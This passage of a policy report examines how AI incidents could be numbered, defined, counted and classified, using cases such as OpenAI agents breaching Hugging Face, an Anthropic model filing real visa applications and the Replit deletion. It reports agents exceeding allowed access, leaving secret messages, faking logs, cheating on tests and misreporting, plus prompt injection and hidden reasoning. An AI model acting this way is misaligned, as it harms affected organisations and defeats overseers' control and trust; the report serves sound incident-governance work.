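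CVE's requirement that a flaw violate a security policy is also a serious obstacle. CVE could drop that requirement for AI, but CNAs would then have to judge whether a model had done something its users did not want. Most of their staff are security experts, and the requirement means they do not have to judge every other complaint about a product. CVE also excludes products that were never publicly available, so it could not number misbehaviour that a company found in a model before release.

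Finally, CVE has little spare capacity. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) quotes a forecast of about 70,000 new CVEs in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. Misalignment might add relatively few CVEs, because one number would cover a tendency however often it appeared. But each could take a long time to check, because the behaviour may not appear in every test. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the Replit case, the models did not wipe the records every time, so a CNA that tested for the behaviour once might see nothing wrong.

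Even if CVE overcame these problems, its numbers would identify flaws, not events. If the deletions at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS had all resulted from one flaw, they would share one CVE number, and a researcher would need three separate identifiers to tell them apart. An incident record could usefully cite a CVE number where one exists, but it would also need its own identifier.

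## What counts as an AI incident, and as one incident

Before anyone can number AI incidents, they have to decide which events qualify and where one incident ends and the next begins. Organisations currently make both decisions differently, so two organisations could describe the same episode accurately and still disagree about whether it was an incident, or whether it was one incident or twenty.

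### Five definitions

The AI Incident Database has the broadest of the main definitions. Its editors accept an event if someone alleges that an AI system harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives Uber's self-driving cars as an example of near harm. The cars ran red lights, and only circumstances outside the system prevented harm.

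Under the OECD's definition, an AI incident must have led to actual harm, directly or indirectly, and can be a single event or a series of events. Harm covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to property, communities or the environment, and violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. The OECD uses "hazard" for something that could lead to such harm but has not.

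Lawmakers have chosen narrower definitions, because an event that meets a legal definition usually has to be reported. Sidhu and colleagues compare several of them. Under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" involves death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Only the part about fundamental rights has no severity requirement.

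California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable ones. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without permission, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
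4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

MultiState (2025) summarises the law's definition of a catastrophe as injury to at least 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The definition also depends on the type of conduct. According to *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a guide by the law firm Skadden, qualifying conduct includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control.

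New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, now uses California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

| Definition | Does possible harm count? | Severity threshold | Behaviour during testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes, if harm nearly happened | None | No exclusion |
| OECD | No, it is a hazard | None | Covered, since "development" is in the definition |
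| EU AI Act | No | Serious harm, except for breaches of fundamental rights | Not mentioned |
| SB 53 | Only in the deception clause | Death, injury or catastrophe, except in the deception clause | Excluded from the deception clause if the test was designed to elicit deception |
| RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |

California's threshold depends on the kind of harm as well as the amount. If a developer lost control of a model and it injured one person, the developer would have to report it. If the model broke into another company's computer systems and stole data without injuring anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the damage was catastrophic or the deception clause applied.

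In the wording of SB 53 that Sidhu and colleagues quote, only the deception clause excludes any tests, and it excludes only those meant to bring out the deception. A test that injured someone could still be reportable under the other clauses. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, instead describes all of SB 53's reporting duties as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

### Three events

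Three recent events, a demonstration, a break-in and a set of unwanted forms, show how much the choice of definition matters.

The demonstration is EchoLeak, the 2025 finding that a stranger's email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak its user's data. Researchers showed the attack worked but did not report that anyone had used it against a real customer.

The break-in happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models gained internet access that OpenAI had not meant to give them. Many were stuck on very hard test questions and searched other companies' systems for the answers. They ran commands on dozens of servers at Hugging Face and obtained some private data. Agents running on an internal research model did most of this,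 but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also copied private test data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a similar account of the damage. The company found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

The unwanted forms were visa applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. In *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), a State Department official said that the department had processed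 none of them and that nobody had compromised its systems.

Anthropic and the government described this activity differently. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) names no agency and groups its examples by behaviour. In one group, Claude submitted "a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems".

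The next table applies each definition to the three events. Apart from California's decision on Hugging Face, the entries are interpretations, not official rulings. The RAISE Act entries show how the act would have applied if it had already been in force.

| Definition | Copilot demonstration | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Probably not an incident | Incident | Arguably an incident, as near harm |
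| OECD | Hazard | Probably an incident | Probably a hazard |
| EU AI Act | Not serious | Disputed | Probably not serious |
| SB 53 | Not reportable | Not reportable, according to a state official | Probably not reportable |
| RAISE Act | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |

None of the five definitions of an incident clearly covers all three events. The Hugging Face breach comes closest to meeting all five, but the two state laws probably exclude it.

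#### The Copilot demonstration

The AI Incident Database has a second type of record, the "issue", for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) models the two types on computer security, where a flaw in a web server is distinct from the exposure of somebody's data. In a blog post about the paper, McGregor and colleagues give the example of researchers who found that small changes to a street sign could fool a machine learning system. The finding did not count as an incident because nobody had yet exploited the vulnerability. The same reasoning would make the Copilot demonstration an issue.

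The database's practice is less consistent than that ruling suggests. When *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* searched it for cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, three of the 12 matching incidents were reports of safety tests. An editor could therefore argue that a test of Copilot also counts as an incident.

This uncertainty matters little for the Copilot flaw, which already has a CVE number. But a similar demonstration of misbehaviour without an attacker would usually have no CVE number, so it could end up with no identifier if a database rejected it.

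#### The Hugging Face breach

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Nobody was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Still, a cyberattack that no human directed looks like the kind of conduct the law was meant to cover.

The deception clause is a closer call because it requires no injury or damage. Mission Local reports that, according to the research nonprofit METR, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, so the exclusion for tests meant to elicit deception may not apply. Reasonable people could still disagree about whether the agents' behaviour showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

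In Europe, the dispute is about what "serious" means. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach, and that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They argue that OpenAI may not have had to report the breach, because it did not cause death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The European Commission's guidance does count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

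#### The visa applications

The AI Incident Database would have to decide whether 20 incomplete applications nearly harmed anyone. According to McGregor and colleagues, such decisions usually depend on whether somebody alleges that an event meets the definition. The government alleged fraudulent use and told Anthropic to help "any harmed Americans", so an editor would have grounds to accept the case as an incident. Someone who had only Anthropic's account might reasonably call it an issue instead, because the company describes the impact as minimal.

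None of the other four definitions fits the visa case well, because they are mainly about harm. The case is striking because the model was supposed to stay inside an exercise and instead dealt with a real government department without asking.

A week after Anthropic's disclosure, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, all US agencies, published voluntary guidance with a definition that covers this kind of event. Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected. A "control near-miss" is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

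Hoefer thinks the visa case looks much like a control incident, and the Hugging Face breach is an even clearer one. The Copilot demonstration is not one, because the guidance excludes events caused primarily by an adversary's instructions. The agencies' definition therefore roughly matches the failures without an adversary that CVE usually leaves out. It also leaves some room for disagreement about which uninstructed actions are significant.

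#### Whether the definitions need to agree

Many safety researchers want broader legal definitions. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It notes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. If a company has to report a loss of control only when someone is hurt, regulators will miss the cases they could learn from with the least harm.

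A broader reporting duty would have drawbacks. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law does not aim to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. Agents under test often break small rules, and a regulator that received a report of each case would need staff to find the important ones. Companies might also test less, or examine the results less closely, if each discovery created a legal obligation.

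McGregor and colleagues suggest a compromise with two types of record. US aviation authorities require reports of accidents but mostly leave reports of lesser incidents voluntary. An AI company could similarly disclose an event without conceding that it was an incident, perhaps in return for a waiver of penalties, and leave its classification until later.

A shared numbering scheme can work without settling what counts as an incident. An organisation that wants to refer to the visa applications needs a number for them, whether or not SB 53 covers them. The record can state which definitions the event meets and who decided. Regulators can then change their thresholds without anyone renumbering old events, and researchers who want only cases of actual harm can leave out the rest.

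### Incidents that repeat

Organisations that agree on what qualifies as an AI incident can still count incidents differently, because most AI systems run many times and the same system can fail many people in nearly the same way. The AI Incident Database tries to deal with this by having its editors file repeats under the original incident as "variants".

McGregor and colleagues use facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints in the Palestinian territories to explain why variants are needed. The database had received at least nine reports about these systems, but its editors had not accepted them as incidents because none described a known misidentification of a Palestinian. Under the proposed rules, editors could file the reports as issues. The first known misidentification would become an incident, and later ones would be variants of it. Without variants, editors would have to research and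 classify every misidentification separately, and they could not keep up.

Variants reduce the work but make it hard to cite a particular event, because one incident number now covers several. McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed a longer identifier:

`NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#`

The namespace is a code for the organisation that assigned the number. The first number identifies the incident and the second identifies the variant. If the database used this format for the Replit deletion, the original event would be AIID:1152 and a later variant might be AIID:1152.3. An identifier without a variant number refers to the original event, so existing citations would remain valid.

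The namespace is meant for a future in which many countries have their own incident databases and exchange records. It lets two databases each have an incident 1152 without confusion, but it does not ensure that each event has only one identifier. If a French database recorded the Replit deletion as FR:88, that identifier would not link it to AIID:1152. The databases would still need a crosswalk matching their identifiers, or an agreement to reuse the identifier from whichever database recorded the event first.

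More seriously, the variant number contains a judgement. AIID:1152.3 implies that the event had the same causes as the Replit deletion. If an investigator later found a different cause, the database's editors would have to keep a misleading identifier or issue a new one. They could avoid this by giving every event a plain number and recording any resemblance to an earlier event in a separate field.

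### Where an event begins and ends

Some incidents have no obvious beginning or end. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty components came into use. The harm continued long after the accusations, and some children went into foster care. An editor could treat the scandal as one incident or treat the harm to each family as its own.

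The Hugging Face breach is better documented, but it is still unclear where the incident begins and ends. OpenAI's timeline starts on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents. Agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services on 4 July and began using Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. OpenAI's staff opened a security incident about the outage on 5 July, before anyone there understood what the agents were doing. An editor who counted each of OpenAI's internal tickets as an incident would have at least two.

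The choice of unit changes the total just as much. OpenAI describes a single incident. The agents got into the systems of three organisations: OpenAI, Hugging Face and a customer of the cloud company Modal. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). These figures are compatible because they count incidents, organisations, agents and events respectively.

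### How news reports split and merge events

A database that relies on the news has to work out which articles are about the same event. The OECD's monitor does this by clustering articles, with a four-day processing window. That may be enough for an event that the press covers only once, but the facts about AI incidents often come out in stages.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model was behind it. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July and published its full account on 26 August. Articles about these three announcements would fall into different four-day windows, so the monitor could create three records for one breach. Matching by company name might not help, because the earliest articles could not have named OpenAI as the source of the attack.

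A longer window would reduce splitting but raise the risk of merging separate events. The result also depends on which date the software uses. *Scheming in the wild* allowed up to 60 days between merged reports. Anthropic's model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August, at least 62 days later. A 60-day rule based on when the model acted would therefore separate the May application from the others. A rule based on report dates would keep them together, since Anthropic disclosed them all in October.

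Journalists can also combine events that a database should keep separate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) covers both the visa applications and a fabricated murder tip to the Philadelphia police, which came from a different Anthropic model. Software that allowed only one event per article would merge the two. The article appeared on 5 December, eight weeks after the first reports, so the software might also record it as a new incident.

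Correcting these problems is easier than preventing them. If a database has three records for the Hugging Face breach, an editor can merge them and keep the old numbers as aliases, as the Agent Incident Registry does. Splitting a record that covers two events takes more work, because people who cited the old number may have meant either one.

### Counting the visa applications

The visa case is a good test of counting rules because it is small and fairly well documented. The totals in the table assume that every application involved the same failure, a practice form that did not load.

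| What counts as one incident | Total | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each application | 20 | The model filed one in May and 19 in August |
| Each test run | 2 to 20 | The May and August applications almost certainly came from different runs, and no run without an application counts |
| Each model | 1 | The State Department official attributed all the applications to one testing model |
| Each underlying cause | 1 | The practice form failed to load and the model used the real one |

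Each of these totals is valid for a different purpose. The State Department would want to know about all 20 applications, because its staff might have had to deal with each one. An engineer looking for the fault would want to treat them as one case. A researcher estimating how often models leave a test environment needs the number of runs.

The choice also affects trends. Incidents rose from one in May to 19 in August if each application counts as an incident, but stayed at one a month if each model does. Either trend could mislead, because Anthropic may have run the test more often in August. As *A pragmatic classification framework* points out, raw counts combine how often people report incidents, how much they use the systems and how often each use causes harm. The 20 applications would mean that the model did this almost every time if the company ran the test 20 times, but only about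 once in a thousand runs if it ran the test 20,000 times.

Anthropic does not seem to count every run as an incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic found four cases in which its models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests and acted against real systems. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked another company's website in four separate runs. The same outside partner built the evaluations in all four cases. The total is therefore four when counted by case, at least seven by run and one by partner.

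The count by cause is the least stable because it depends on how broadly one describes the cause. If the cause was the faulty practice form, it accounts for the 20 visa applications. If the cause was a model's tendency to submit real forms during a test, it may also account for the false tip to the police, and one cause would then cover 21 submissions by two models.

### Why the test for software flaws is hard to apply

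CVE counts flaws separately if they can be fixed independently. This test works fairly well for software because a repair usually changes a known part of the code, and the developer can check what else it affects.

Developers have less control over what they change when they retrain a model. Training adjusts the weights that produce all the model's behaviour, so training it to stop one behaviour can weaken, strengthen or replace others. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach identified four patterns of misbehaviour: cheating on tasks, persistence when a task seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. If further training made the agents less persistent, they might also cheat less, because many of them cheated only after failing to solve the task honestly. OpenAI could train the model and measure the results, but nobody could say beforehand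 whether the four patterns could be fixed separately.

The same difficulty arises with Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, in which the company found two problems recurring at different levels of severity. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both problems in documentation for earlier models. An editor applying CVE's test would have to decide whether the mild and severe forms were one flaw, and whether a newer model had the same flaw as its predecessor or a similar but separate one.

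Developers can also often fix a flaw in more than one place. Anthropic could have prevented the visa applications by fixing the practice form, by cutting off access to live websites, or by training the model to stop when a form failed to load. EconoTimes reports that the company switched off some live web capabilities and added oversight. This should prevent more visa applications from the same test, but the model might still submit real forms elsewhere. Whether the flaw is now fixed depends on whether it was in the test or in the model.

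Counting flaws becomes harder when a model runs in many products. Under CVE's rules, two products that contain the same faulty code share one number. If an AI model counted as shared code, every product built on it would share a number for the same tendency, even though the consequences could be very different. A model that deletes files without permission can destroy a company's database when it runs in a coding agent with access to that database, but not when it runs in a chatbot that only produces text. The agent's developer could restrict its access, and the model's developer could independently retrain the model, but neither fix would determine how many flaws there had been.

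### Separate records for events and faults

The best way to handle these difficulties is to give each event its own number and link it to a separate record of the recurring fault. Software security already uses a similar division, with CVE listing individual vulnerabilities and CWE listing the types of weakness behind them. An AI scheme would need this division even more, because people usually know that an event happened long before they know why.

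In such a scheme, the records for Anthropic's two cases might look like this.

| Event record | Number of submissions | Linked fault records |
|---|---|---|
| Visa applications, May and August 2026 | 20 | Model submits real forms during a test; practice form fails to load |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, July 2026 | 1 | Model submits real forms during a test |

Suppose Anthropic later found that the two models had submitted real forms for different reasons. An editor would split the fault record in two and change one link. The event numbers would stay the same, so nobody would have to correct citations to them. If nobody knew the cause, the editor could leave the link empty and still give the event a number.

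This arrangement has two weaknesses. Companies hold most of the evidence about causes, so outsiders may have to guess at the links or accept a company's explanation of its own failure. The scheme would still need a rule for what counts as one event, because separating events from faults does not decide whether the visa case should have one record or 20.

One workable rule would be to open one record when the same AI system does the same kind of thing to the same person or organisation, and to list the dates and number of acts in it. The visa case would then be one event with 20 applications, and the false police tip would be another. Claude Opus 4.7's four attacks on one website would also be one event, which matches how Anthropic seems to have counted them. The deletions at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS would be three events because they affected three organisations.

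The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify under this rule. Hundreds of agents running on two models took part, so "the same AI system" would have to mean the whole group. The rule would also produce separate records for Hugging Face, Modal's customer and OpenAI, although OpenAI describes one incident. An editor could link the three records to a parent record for the whole operation. People would still disagree about some cases, but they would be applying the same rule. Researchers who prefer a different unit could use the counts inside each record.

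When a chatbot has millions of users, it is impossible to file a separate record for each person affected, so a single record has to cover a number of people that nobody knows exactly. *A pragmatic classification framework* therefore estimates a range for the number of harms in each record. For its question about chatbots and self-harm, it found two matching records from 2024, with one harm each. The 12 from 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, mainly because three of them combined many people's experiences. In the same database, the number of records rose sixfold while the estimated number of harms rose at least five-thousandfold.

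## Categories for agent failures and misaligned behaviour

Once an event has a record, people want to know what kind of failure it was, if only to find similar ones. Organisations have published many taxonomies for this purpose, and most can coexist because they classify different aspects of the same event.

### What each taxonomy asks

Some taxonomies sort incidents by the harm they caused. A widely used one comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Krawczyk and colleagues list its four requirements for an AI harm: someone or something that was harmed, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. CSET separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has happened from harm that might happen. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*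 builds on CSET's categories. It rates each incident from negligible to catastrophic on 13 kinds of harm, so one incident can count under several.

MIT also has a causal taxonomy, which the AI Incident Database hosts. It classifies incidents by who or what was responsible (a human, an AI or something else), whether the harm was intentional, and when in the system's life it arose. MIT's domain taxonomy sorts incidents into seven broad areas of risk, such as discrimination and malicious use, and 24 narrower ones.

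The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy is used to identify the technical fault behind an incident. An annotator records what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong. For a face recognition system, the goal might be identifying people, the method a neural network and the failure a lack of suitable training data. The annotator marks each label "known" or "potential" and can attach the passage that supports it. The distinction between known and potential is useful because a news report seldom has enough detail to establish a technical cause.

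Security specialists want to know how an attack worked. The OWASP list by Sotiropoulos and colleagues has ten categories:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents

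MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is much more detailed. It lists attackers' goals, which it calls tactics, and the techniques they use to achieve them. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases. Because ATLAS describes adversaries, it has no natural category for failures without an attacker.

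Other researchers classify failures by which part of an agent's work went wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven systems in which several agents work together. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups: specification, as when an agent disobeys its task or role; coordination, as when one agent ignores another's input; and verification, as when the agents stop too early or approve a wrong result. They call the coordination failures "inter-agent misalignment", so someone who searched several databases for "misalignment" would find these failures mixed in with cases of models pursuing goals that nobody gave them.

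MAST covers agents on the same team. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. They found 20 failure modes and grouped them under discovering and delegating to other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and conduct.

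Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) separates security failures, which damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures unique to agents from failures, such as bias, that are already familiar in other AI systems.

An Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, and the case shows how these questions relate. The labels below are interpretations, since none of these organisations has published a classification of the case.

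| Question | Taxonomy | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| What harm did it do? | CSET | Possible harm at most, since the State Department processed none of the applications |
| Who or what caused it, and when? | MIT causal | An AI, during testing; intent disputed, since the White House called the applications fraudulent |
| What was the technical fault? | GMF | Practice form failed to load (known); model misjudged what it was allowed to do (potential) |
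| What was the security risk? | OWASP | Tool misuse or rogue agents |
| How did the attacker do it? | ATLAS | None, since there was no attacker |
| Is it a safety or a security failure? | Microsoft, 2025 | Probably safety |
| Which part of the work failed? | MAST | Perhaps disobeying the task, although MAST covers teams of agents |

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, but annotation is optional, and Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. A search for a GMF failure therefore finds only the incidents that somebody has annotated. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, found that as of September 2024 neither the AI Incident Database nor the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, had a standard field for an incident's cause or severity.

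### The vocabulary of misalignment

Safety researchers have their own terms for misaligned behaviour. The table gives the usual meaning of six of them and separates what an investigator could find in a complete log from what they would have to infer.

| Term | Usual meaning | What a log could show | What someone must infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Meeting the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose | The agent met the target by an odd route | What the person giving the instruction meant |
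| Reward hacking | Getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring | The agent skipped or altered the tests | That training or testing had rewarded this route |
| Deception | Leading someone to believe something false | A false statement, and data that contradicted it | That the agent had taken in the data and meant to mislead |
| Sandbagging | Deliberately doing worse on a test than one could | A low score here and a high one elsewhere | That the agent held back on purpose |
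| Sabotage | Deliberately damaging work or weakening safeguards | A deleted file or a disabled monitor | That damage was the aim |
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing a goal that the developers did not want | A series of concealed actions | The goal, and that the concealment served it |

Many people use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" interchangeably. Strictly, reward hacking requires a reward, the score that training uses to shape a model's behaviour. If a developer tells an agent to make all the tests pass and it deletes the ones that fail, that is specification gaming. It is also reward hacking if the agent's training rewarded it for passing tests. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* mentions an evaluation in which one of OpenAI's agents planned to cheat by skipping tests. The plan was visible in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts.

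The last four terms require an inference about the agent's purpose, and that inference is easy to get wrong. One agent that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied could fetch web pages by running scripts, but it claimed to have no web access because its built-in browser tool was off. It would have scored far below its ability on a test of web research, and an outsider might have suspected sandbagging. The researchers attribute the claim to a mismatch between the agent's abilities and its own assessment of them.

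AI companies do not use a common vocabulary for their own incidents either. OpenAI identified four patterns in the Hugging Face breach. Three of them, including cheating, mostly describe what the agents did, while the other, adopting goals from other agents, describes what they were trying to achieve.

Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity incidents focuses on the model's judgement. It found that Claude would disregard or misread signs that it was on the real internet. This finding combines two different failures, since misreading evidence is a mistake and disregarding it is arguably worse. Some of what OpenAI calls cheating might also be what Anthropic calls the narrow pursuit of a task. A researcher who pooled the two companies' reports would have to guess how far the headings overlap.

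xAI gave a different kind of explanation in May 2025, when its chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, the company said that a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This explanation makes no claim about the model's goals, and anyone with the old and new prompts could test it.

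Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) defines "goal hijacking" as an adversary's use of instructions that look like part of the task but redirect the agent's ultimate goal. OpenAI's agents also took on outside goals, but they got them from other agents in the same test. An editor could easily file both under one heading, although only Microsoft's category involves an attacker.

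### Actions and inferred goals

Labels that report an action should be easier to share than labels that infer a goal, for three reasons.

1. Anyone with adequate logs can check whether an agent performed an action.
2. The same action often fits several goals, and the available evidence seldom shows which one the agent had, or whether it had one at all.
3. When the evidence does not settle a question, competent people answer it differently, as antivirus analysts did when they sorted malware into families.

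The first premise depends on the word "adequate". Shekkizhar and colleagues warn that gaps in their logs could make an agent seem to have invented a result it had obtained. Words for actions can also contain judgements. "Cheated", unlike "submitted a form", implies that the agent broke a rule.

The same researchers provide good evidence for the second premise. In one run, an agent preparing an antitrust case reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report because the report was "not provided". Another agent had the report, but the first had never contacted that agent. Someone who saw only the finished document could not tell whether this was carelessness or a lie. The logs help by showing that the agent never asked, but an agent might avoid asking for a document it would prefer not to find. Cemri and colleagues similarly note that information may be missing because one agent withheld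 it, another ignored it, or an agent lost track of the earlier conversation.

Sources describe OWASP's "rogue agents" category differently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate it with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes rogue agents as compromised or malicious agents that act as insider threats. Straiker's *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI* describes agents that drift into harmful behaviour while pursuing optimisation goals. An agent that a hacker had taken over would fit Palo Alto Networks' description but not Straiker's. The two companies could therefore each apply the label correctly under their own descriptions and still count different incidents.

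The exceptions are cases where the goal is written down. In one group of their scenarios, Shekkizhar and colleagues gave an agent a private memo instructing it to conceal a particular fact and tell a cover story, so they could be fairly confident about why it misled the other agents. Prompt injection is similar, because the planted text often states what the attacker wants. In a misalignment incident, no document states the goal because nobody asked for the behaviour, so an investigator has to infer the goal from the behaviour.

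Many safety researchers would reply that they need to know the causes. Suppose two agents each delete a company's database. One mistook it for a test copy, and the other was hiding evidence that its work had failed. Separating test data from live data would prevent the first deletion. It might also prevent the second, but the company would still be using a model that tries to destroy evidence. A list that recorded only "deleted database" would group the more dangerous case with an accident. The deception clause in California's SB 53 also depends on the model's purpose.

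*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides the causes of incidents into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as the tools an agent had; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. It also identifies evidence that would help investigators test for each kind of cause, including activity logs and system documentation. Public databases rarely contain this evidence.

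The reply is right that researchers need to know the cause of a failure, but that doesn't make the cause easier to identify. Even a model's chain of thought, the most direct evidence of its goal, can stop revealing that goal. The same paper cites an experiment in which researchers penalised models for reasoning about reward hacking and found that this could lead the models to hide the behaviour. A chain of thought that reveals misbehaviour is therefore good evidence of it, but the absence of such reasoning is much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

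### A two-part record

An incident record can serve both purposes if it describes what the system did separately from one or more suspected causes. For each cause, the record would state who suspects it and how confident they are. GMF's labels, "known" and "potential", are a simple way to state that confidence.

OpenAI's flattering model is a good test case for failure categories. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made it, in OpenAI's words, "overly flattering or agreeable". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recounts that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company suspected several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI thought they "may have played a part" when combined.

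| Part of the record | Entry | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed action | GPT-4o flattered and agreed with users too much after the update | Known | OpenAI's statement |
| Suspected cause | Several changes to the model combined badly | Potential | OpenAI's hypothesis |
| Suspected cause | Users had given better feedback to agreeable answers than to correct ones | Potential | Earlier research on feedback |
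| Inferred goal | The model sought users' approval | Potential, at most | The behaviour itself |

One researcher might call this reward hacking, arguing that the model had learned to win approval instead of giving correct answers. Another might call it an unforeseen side effect of combining several updates. Both could still use the same first row and find the incident under the same description. If OpenAI later traced the problem to one change, an editor would revise only the second row.

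The test also exposes two weaknesses. "Too much" is a judgement, and a measurement would be better, such as how often the model endorsed a wrong answer before and after the update. Two levels of confidence are also too few, because a company's guess, a finding from its logs and a cause that outsiders have reproduced are all "potential" until somebody decides to call them "known". Stating the kind of evidence would be more informative. For the Replit deletion, the record could list the evidence as a similar loss that outside researchers reproduced with a shared database, without having the original logs.

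The GPT-4o case is also fairly easy, because the main dispute is about how training went wrong. In a harder case, such as the Replit agent's false answer about the rollback, the first part would record that the agent told its user something untrue. The second part would list "deception" as one possible explanation and the agent not knowing what the platform could do as another.

### Measuring agreement

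Researchers can test a taxonomy by having two people label the same cases independently. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree, but some agreement happens by chance, especially if one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

Suppose two readers each judge whether 100 incident reports describe deception. A kappa of 1 means they agree on every report, and a kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

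| | Second reader: deception | Second reader: no deception |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: deception | 30 | 10 |
| First reader: no deception | 10 | 50 |

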